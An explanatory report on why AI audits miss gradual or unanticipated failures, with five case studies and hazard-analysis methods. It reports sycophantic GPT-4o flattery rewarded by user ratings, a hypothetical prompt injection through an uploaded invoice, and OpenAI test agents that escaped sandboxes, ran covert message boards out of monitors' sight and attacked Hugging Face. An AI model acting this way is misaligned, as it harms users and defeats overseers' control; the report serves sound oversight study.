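# How audits detect gradual or unanticipated failures in AI systems

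## What is an AI audit, and which failures are hard for it to see?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated claims or criteria. Someone other than the builders does the audit and reports a conclusion. Auditors have long checked company accounts, food production and aircraft in this way. AI audits are newer, and auditors have not yet agreed on common terms, methods or standards for them.

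Most audits start from a list of ways the system could go wrong, which engineers call failure modes, and auditors check for each one where they expect it to occur. This method is poorly suited to two kinds of failure, which can overlap. A gradual failure builds up in steps that are each too small to attract attention. An unanticipated failure is one whose kind or location is not on the list.

### Audits, evaluations, red teaming and monitoring

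Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check the leading AI developers, uses the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. Researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying.

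Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers, trying to make the system misbehave and adapting their approach as they learn. Because they are free to improvise, they may find a failure that nobody had listed in advance. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process but still call loosely structured red teaming essential for discovering new failure modes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining it with the other parts of a wider testing programme.

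Monitoring is the measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives it three purposes: to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to identify unexpected consequences of using the system in new or changing settings. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results less valid. The report argues that tests before release cannot serve these purposes, because they mostly take place in controlled environments and because an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

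An audit may draw on all three activities. What it adds is a standard to measure against and a judgement from someone independent.

| Activity | Purpose | Usual timing | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measure what a system can do or tends to do | Mostly before release | The developer or outsiders |
| Red teaming | Find ways to make a system misbehave | Before release, and sometimes after | The developer's staff or outsiders |
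| Monitoring | Track how a system behaves in real use | After release, often continuously | Usually whoever develops or runs the system |
| Audit | Judge whether claims are true and practice meets a standard | At intervals, after major events or, in some proposals, continuously | Someone other than the builders |

Definitions of an AI audit vary. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts continuous monitoring after deployment as a type of audit. Separating the two is useful because monitoring produces a stream of measurements, while an audit produces a judgement as of a particular date. Some recent proposals make this distinction less clear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer on a continuing basis, with access like an employee's. It also describes assessments that happen periodically, after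 an event, when the developer chooses, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses.

Independence is a matter of degree too. Many companies have internal audit departments that are somewhat separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence either. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess or what their reports must include.

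Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The definition includes evaluation against standards because a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system" would pass verification easily, and the result would be worth very little. An audit can still miss a failure that the company's claims don't rule out and the standards don't cover, unless the auditors look for it on their own initiative.

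### From claim to conclusion

Suppose a furniture retailer has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can pay refunds up to a fixed sum. The audit begins with the retailer's claim that the assistant never shows one customer's details to another. The auditors then set criteria for what evidence would be enough to show that the claim is true. They might require that the assistant reveal no other customer's details in a set of test conversations, and that it have permission to open only the logged-in customer's record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fix such criteria in advance and draw them from regulation, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. They concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set yet exists for frontier AI.

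The scope comes next, and it sets which components, behaviours, people, records and period the audit examines. The auditors might test only the public chat window, in English, in the version running in March, and leave out everything the assistant does for the retailer's own staff. Within that scope, they gather evidence by running the test conversations, reading the logs and interviewing the engineers. Finally, they report a conclusion. A careful one would be that they found no disclosure in the English public chat in March. Brundage and colleagues also expect the report to state what the auditors left out and why, their reasoning, any reservations, and an assurance level, which is how much confidence readers should place in the result.

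The retailer made a claim about the assistant, but the auditors reached a conclusion about only one chat window, one language and one month. This is fine as long as readers keep those limits in mind. If they don't, they make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, treating a sound finding about a part as if it applied to the whole. The steps are also less orderly in practice than on paper. Auditors may discover halfway through that the staff tools matter more than the chat window, and the same proposal would let them change the scope then.

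### Speed and foresight

Failures differ in how fast they arrive and in how far anyone foresaw them. A sudden failure can go from absent to obvious in a day, while a gradual one has no single day when it becomes obvious. Some failures are on the auditors' list and have a test. Others are on the list but were dismissed because someone judged them too unlikely or too mild. A failure can also be missing from the list, either because the auditors never considered that kind of failure or because they expected it in a different place. The retailer can provide an example of each.

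Checklists work best for sudden failures that have a test. If the assistant shows a customer somebody else's address, the disclosure test should catch it. But the test can't catch a leak that starts after it is run. If the retailer passes in March and its supplier switches in April to a model that leaks addresses, the checklist still shows the March pass. A gradual failure can get through even when the test runs on time. Suppose the auditors check each quarter how many refunds the assistant works out correctly, and tolerate a small drop from the quarter before. If accuracy slips every quarter but stays within the tolerance, every audit passes. After two years the assistant is far worse than when it started, but nobody has compared it with the original baseline.

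Discounted failures are listed on the audit checklist but never tested. The retailer's engineers once noted that a customer might hide instructions to the assistant inside an attached document. They rated the risk as remote because customers hardly ever attached anything, and the checklist marked it "accepted", with no reminder to review it if that changed. The website later gained an upload button, and an invoice with hidden instructions got the assistant to pay a stranger. The engineers had also noted that staff who approve large refunds might stop reading them, but dismissed the idea because at the time everybody read every one. Approvals then got a little quicker each month, a possible sign that staff were reading less. The checklist missed this because it covered only whether a person approved each large refund, and a person always did.

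An audit can test for the right kind of failure in the wrong place. Suppose the disclosure test covers only the chat window, but the assistant also writes delivery notes for couriers. If a new template suddenly starts copying the whole customer record into those notes, the test will miss it. Or auditors might test refund advice in single exchanges, while the errors develop gradually over complaints that last for weeks, as the assistant builds on its own earlier summaries. These gaps are easy to overlook because the checklist does include the relevant type of failure. Brundage and colleagues describe a company-level version called portfolio blindness, in which auditors establish that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the same firm.

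The remaining failures are ones that nobody listed. No one at the retailer imagined that customers would send their own AI agents to argue for refunds. One night, one of these agents and the retailer's assistant get stuck in a loop of orders and refunds that runs until morning. The audit didn't test for this because it wasn't on the checklist, but the staff discover it when they come in. A gradual failure can go unnoticed for much longer. The assistant files a summary of each complaint and later uses those summaries to answer new ones. Each round drops some unusual details, until the records no longer show the odd complaints that used to give early warning of a dangerous product. This is hard for an audit to detect because the checklist doesn't cover it, nothing looks wrong on any particular day, and the records an auditor would consult have lost the details that would reveal the problem.

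*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working AI agent system, uses the term "blank categories" for dimensions that no existing check addressed. Applying those checks more diligently would not have covered them. The study concerns a single system whose operators reviewed their own defences, so it cannot show how common such gaps are elsewhere, but the same reasoning applies to other systems. That reasoning also suggests why discounted and unlisted failures need different remedies. Someone can check whether the reasons for discounting a failure still hold, but an unlisted failure has no such reasons to revisit, so someone has to search for it.

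### Four places where slow change arises

First, the world around a fixed model can change. When the retailer starts selling to hotels, the assistant gets questions about bulk orders that no one tested it on. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures that escape measurement, lists such shifts in input among the ways a system's output can change without any update that its operators can see.

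Updates to the model are another source. Many organisations rent a model from a provider and call it by a fixed name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen behind that name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers it, for example through safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either way, the provider decides alone and may announce the change only in documentation that it can edit at any time. Brundage and colleagues add that changes to the surrounding configuration, such as standing instructions, tools and memory, can alter behaviour even when the model stays the same.

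An update happens all at once, but its effects are often slow to appear. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing for businesses, gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. No error message appears, satisfaction scores begin to dip, and the problem continues for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern. Several small updates in a row can also add up to a change that none of them would have caused alone.

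Gradual change can build up within a single long conversation or agent run (a stretch of work in which the system takes many actions by itself), sometimes in as little as an hour. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a user can spread a harmful goal over many harmless-looking messages, so that checking each message separately finds nothing even as the whole conversation becomes unsafe. If the system keeps a memory between sessions, a bad entry can keep influencing it long after the original exchange.

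The fourth place is the people and the organisation that rely on the system. Even when the model and its inputs hold steady, "calibration debt" can grow. This is Kasneci and Kasneci's term for a widening gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Each satisfactory answer raises trust, and severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. Auditors can easily leave this out. Brundage and colleagues include a company's governance and safety culture in their audits, but they place the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI outside their framework's focus, though they say they do not oppose auditing it.

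### The detection assumption

Checking a system at intervals makes sense only under the detection assumption, which is that someone will notice a fault that arises between checks before it does serious harm. Engineers make the same assumption when they discount a risk because they expect to spot it in time, as do companies when they release a system early and rely on monitoring to catch the remaining faults.

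This assumption is often reasonable. The retailer's staff, for example, do notice the overnight loop of refunds. But the assumption holds only if the fault leaves a trace, somebody is looking where the trace appears, and that person recognises the fault and still has the time and authority to act.

Gradual and unanticipated failures are hard for audits to detect. Tools that check only for error messages and slow responses will miss drift, as *AI Assurance* warns, because a slightly worse answer produces neither. If nobody anticipated a failure, probably nobody is looking where it would appear. Even someone who is looking there has to distinguish a small real decline from ordinary variation, which is a statistical problem.

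Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that the hidden failures they describe may also weaken the people and procedures that would have caught errors. For example, when the refund approvers stop reading, that is a failure in itself, and it also removes a safeguard against other failures. Their paper is a perspective piece that does not estimate how often this happens, and they do not use the term "detection assumption". If they are right, however, the assumption can be true when the auditors sign their report and become less true with each month that the system appears to work well.

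## Which AI failures have passed the checks meant to catch them?

The detection assumption failed publicly in each of the five cases below. The organisation had checks in place and went ahead, and the fault then reached users, patients or another company. Four of the cases come from developers of large AI models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and both companies have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The fifth concerns a hospital warning system that predates ChatGPT.

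None of the checks that failed was strictly an audit, because the developers ran them on their own systems. But an outside auditor would probably have relied on much of the same evidence, so an audit could have missed these faults for the same reasons.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI issued within days.

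A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company reviewed such updates. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure personality and skills such as maths and coding. Expert testers talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The April update generally did well in the offline evaluations, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

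The failure was sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release checks measured. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not made their work part of the release process.

Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to detect this because it also relied partly on thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to flatter will get good ratings if users reward flattery.

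OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the launch, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers also reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style rather than sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these reports against the good test results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

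OpenAI noticed the problem itself, with help from its users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore recognized the problem three days after the release began and removed it after about five. This was faster than in the other cases, probably because so many people were using the product and the change was noticeable in ordinary conversation.

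OpenAI then announced changes to its process:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and broaden its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch. This would apply even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
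- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The sycophancy evaluation tests for a problem OpenAI had already found. The rule on blocking launches could do more against failures that nobody has listed, because testers can object to a problem even if no test for it exists. Whether the rule works depends on whether managers act on testers' concerns when the metrics look good.

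### Three bugs hidden in ordinary variation

A few months later, Anthropic's Claude models began to give worse answers, although the company had not meant to change their quality. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models caused the decline. Anthropic normally checked changes to this infrastructure with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released each change to a small "canary" group first, to limit how many people a fault would affect.

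On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began inserting out-of-place characters into some answers, such as Thai or Chinese in a reply to an English question. A third bug came with a change to the code that selects each next word, made on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). The change exposed an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked that fault, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

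On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and appeared at different rates on different platforms. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none, because once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

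Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still give a correct final answer. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. At first, only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if every one had produced a wrong answer, the average score would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

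The same fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A company that monitors the average request can therefore see little wrong while some customers correctly report a problem.

Anthropic discovered the bugs because frequent, persistent user reports prompted it to open an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the first bug appeared. The company deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. It reversed the compiler-related change for Opus 3, one of the affected models, only on 12 September, after noticing further user reports. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The company's incident log, *Model output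 quality* (2025), records the case as closed on 17 September.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The second measure suggests another weakness in the old checks, since a test on a separate copy of the system would miss any fault in how live requests reach the servers, however sensitive the test was.

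### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI anticipated the danger of its models responding harmfully to people at risk of suicide. Since early 2023, it has trained them not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who express suicidal intent towards help. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, automatically block responses they recognise as going against this training. According to OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode, its safety evaluations also covered questions about suicide.

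In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of its safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but eventually give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages over a long time.

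OpenAI wrote only that it had "learned over time" about the problem. It mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but named no one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported the admission alongside a lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's general statement about long conversations does not establish what happened in Adam's.

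It is therefore unclear who found the weakness or how long it took to find. OpenAI did not say when the weakness was discovered, how often the safeguards failed, or after how many messages they began to weaken. Its dates show only that the earliest of these safeguards were more than two years old when it published the statement.

OpenAI also did not disclose the length of its test conversations. They seem likely to have been too short, since OpenAI said the safeguards held up better in short exchanges, and a test that stopped after a few messages would have detected the hotline referral and recorded a pass. OpenAI may instead have tested long conversations, seen some weakening and judged it acceptable, but this seems less likely.

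This failure builds up gradually within a single conversation. Repeating a short test more often would not help, because each repetition would start a new conversation.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that the company also claimed reliability above 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* directly addresses the suspected gap by describing new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

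Signs of danger can be spread over several conversations. In an account of work on its GPT-5.5 Instant model, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These are the developer's own measurements, and they don't show that the problem is solved. OpenAI still called recognizing risks that become clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

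### Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, which sells software for electronic health records, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The result was good enough that few outsiders had an obvious reason to doubt the model, and outsiders could not easily examine how it worked because it was proprietary.

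The problem appeared when researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested the model on their own patients using a different definition of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis occurring in 7% of the stays. The researchers used diagnostic criteria from two US public health bodies, while the developer's definition drew on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to a summary of the study by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

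The definition of sepsis matters because treatment and billing records tend to identify patients whose illness a doctor has already recognised. A model can predict those records well and still give little early warning of sepsis that nobody has spotted.

Wong and colleagues measured the model's overall performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

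The performance of Epic's sepsis prediction model depended on the alert threshold. At the threshold Michigan Medicine chose, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about one true case for every eight patients flagged, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

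The signs were in the hospital's records, but a doctor who dismissed one false alert could not see the overall pattern, and a missed case produced no alert. Finding the pattern required comparing the scores with the diagnoses over thousands of stays. The patients in the study entered hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and the results came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the first patient was admitted. The weakness may have existed for longer in hospitals that adopted the model earlier.

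Epic and the researchers differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis, but he considered a definition based on billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Epic's test may have been accurate under the definition it used, while hospitals needed to know how well the tool predicted sepsis under a clinically meaningful one.

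Epic replaced this version with version 2 in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere, whereas version 2 trains on each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Both changes address the mismatch that the Michigan study found.

The results for the updated sepsis model are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. However, performance varied considerably between institutions, and many of the alerts were still false. The paper recommends that every hospital validate the model locally and notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing so.

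Another study casts doubt on the usual way of scoring the model, which keeps only the highest of the many risk values calculated during a patient's stay before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compared this method with one that counts every prediction, using 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with the usual method and 0.62 with the other, and the share of warnings that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. The two methods measure different things, but the second may matter more to a nurse who receives the predictions one at a time. How serious the fault appears depends on what is counted, as it did with Claude's routing error.

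### The signs before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and, in most cases, separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

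OpenAI also had a tool well suited to catching such behaviour, but did not run it on the evaluations in this incident. Its chain-of-thought monitors flag signs of misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI had also left out several safeguards it uses in its public products, including classifiers and a system that automatically reviews an agent's actions. It tested the models with fewer restrictions to learn what they were capable of, but did not watch them more closely to compensate.

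The failure built up in this unmonitored area over two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal service, and agents then used the service as an improvised message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report.

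The next sign was an outage of the internal service, which the agents had overloaded by 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Its security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the first board or understand what the contact between agents meant.

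The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, but the information never reached the people who later had to judge how serious the July outage was. A monitoring system offers little protection if its warnings don't reach the people who need them.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials. On 20 July, investigators connected the agents with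 the attack, and OpenAI said so publicly a day later. By then, 69 days had passed since the first message and about a week since the attack's peak.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI asked to study the events of 7–13 July, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, according to Forlini. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during the run, as had attempts to probe the surrounding systems. This gradual change was measurable, but OpenAI describes finding it in a review after the attack.

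OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because for its review the company used findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour in this incident. A monitor from early July would not have had those improvements. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and the June alert had not led anyone to stop the evaluation.

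OpenAI's new rules address both problems. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, can use tools during an evaluation or reinforcement-learning run. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

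### Why the checks missed them

The final table gives one main reason for each miss, although most cases had more than one. The GPT-4o update passed because no test measured sycophancy, but OpenAI also relied on aggregate user ratings, which made the update look successful. At Anthropic, the early damage was spread too thinly to lower an average noticeably, and the company did not run its evaluations continuously on the live systems. The lack of monitoring explains why OpenAI had so little warning in the Hugging Face case, but not why its staff let the evaluation continue after the warning they did get.

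The cases also differ in how they developed. The sycophantic update changed the model suddenly, in a single release. Each of Anthropic's bugs also began suddenly, but their combined effect grew in steps and looked from outside like a slow decline. ChatGPT's safeguards weakened gradually within a conversation. The agents' unauthorised activity built up over two months and ended in a sudden attack. The sepsis model fits neither description, because the Michigan study found a poor match between the model and its setting, not a decline from an earlier level.

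Almost all of these failures were of a known kind. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, trained its models to respond safely to suicidal users and built sandboxes to contain its agents. Anthropic routinely measured the quality of its models' answers, and Epic had tested how well its model predicted sepsis. In most cases, the organisation did not anticipate where, or under what conditions, the problem would appear. This suggests that auditors could find a good deal by looking for known kinds of failure where nobody has looked for them before.

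That conclusion needs caution because somebody eventually found all of these failures. Flattery and garbled answers annoy users, who then complain. The victim of a break-in has its own security staff, and hospitals keep records that researchers can check against a model's scores. A new kind of failure, or one that harms people slowly without giving them anything to complain about, is much less likely to become a published case. Five cases chosen for their detailed accounts cannot show how common each reason is. The detection times probably understate how long failures in general go unnoticed, because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet.

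| Case | Main reason for the miss | Gradual or sudden | Who found it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No test: no release evaluation measured sycophancy | Sudden | OpenAI, with the help of user feedback | 3 days from the start of the release |
| Claude infrastructure bugs, 2025 | Signal lost in an average: the first bug affected 0.8% of one model's requests | Sudden faults whose effect grew in steps | Users, whose reports led Anthropic to investigate | About 3 weeks until the investigation |
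| ChatGPT safeguards, 2025 | Test too short (inferred): the safeguards weakened in long conversations | Gradual within a conversation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Epic sepsis model, 2021 | Conditions unlike the test's: different patients and another definition of sepsis | Neither: a poor match, not a decline | Researchers at a hospital system that used the model | 2.5 years from the first patient studied to publication |
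| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Place not monitored: no chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations | Gradual build-up, then a sudden attack | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 69 days from the first message |

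## How is an audit's scope set, and what falls outside it?

In most of these cases, the organisation knew about the kind of failure but did not look where it occurred. Hazard analysis and negotiation largely determine an audit's scope. Hazard analysis is a systematic attempt to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Auditors negotiate the scope with the company because they usually depend on it for access to its systems, records and staff. A failure can fall outside the scope because the analysis did not identify it, or because the company and the auditors agreed to leave it out.

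### Listing the parts that can break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest forms of hazard analysis. The US military introduced it in the 1940s, and manufacturers and hospitals still use it. The analyst lists the components of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each one could fail, what would happen next and what would catch the failure. The analyst then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

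- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detectability is how likely the failure is to escape notice. A 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss it.

In the traditional version, the analyst multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first.

Suppose a government office uses an AI assistant to read disability benefit claimants' files and draft awards or refusals, which a human reviewer approves, edits or returns. One failure mode is that the assistant overlooks medical evidence and drafts a wrongful refusal. The analyst gives this an 8 for severity and a 4 for occurrence, but only a 2 for detectability, because a reviewer compares every draft with the file. If the office acts only on risks whose three scores multiply to more than 100, it will not act on this one, which scores 64.

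The detectability score expresses the detection assumption as a number. The score is reasonable when the analyst chooses it, but over the following year the reviewers find that the assistant is nearly always right, and they approve its drafts faster and faster. Once they barely read the files, the score should be about 8, which would raise the product to 256. Nobody updates the score, because no component appears to have changed. The assistant is as accurate as before, the software works, and a person still approves every decision.

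The harm can grow even while the assistant improves. Suppose that in January the assistant gets 4 drafts in 100 wrong and the reviewers catch 90% of those, so the office issues 0.4 wrong decisions per 100. By December the assistant gets only 3 drafts in 100 wrong, but the reviewers catch 30% of those, so the office issues 2.1 wrong decisions per 100. An audit of the assistant alone would show an improvement, even though claimants were receiving about five times as many wrong decisions.

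A careful analyst could add "reviewer approves without reading" to the list. But FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so this entry would get its own occurrence score, independent of the assistant's performance, even though the reviewers stop reading because the assistant does so well. FMEA doesn't easily capture a failure that arises from the interaction between two parts that both seem to be working.

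### Tracing control and feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works backwards from the harm. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even when no part has broken.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the benefits office, one loss is that a disabled person goes without money they are entitled to. The corresponding hazard is that the office issues a decision that contradicts the evidence in the file.

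Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and the information they get back. At the benefits office, managers set targets for the reviewers, and the reviewers decide which of the assistant's drafts go out. Managers get a daily count of the decisions issued, while reviewers get the draft and the file. Claimants can appeal, but a separate team handles appeals, often months later.

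The analyst then takes each control action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that is needed | A reviewer does not return a draft that contradicts the file |
| Someone takes an action that creates a hazard | A reviewer approves a wrongful refusal |
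| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A reviewer approves a draft before reading the medical evidence |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | A reviewer stops checking a long file after the first few pages |

Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios, which explain why someone might act this way. People act on what they believe about the system they control. A reviewer who approves a draft before reading the evidence probably believes that the assistant is almost always right. The analyst checks the diagram for anything that would correct that belief if it stopped being true.

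At the benefits office, reviewers would not find out that they had wrongly refused someone. The appeals team does not tell them which decisions it has overturned, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Managers are no better informed, and they see the office issuing decisions faster, which looks like success.

Finding this gap requires evidence that a test of the assistant alone would not need. The auditors could slip drafts with known errors into the queue and compare the share that reviewers catch now with the share they caught in the first month. They would also want the appeal records, the managers' targets, and data covering many months.

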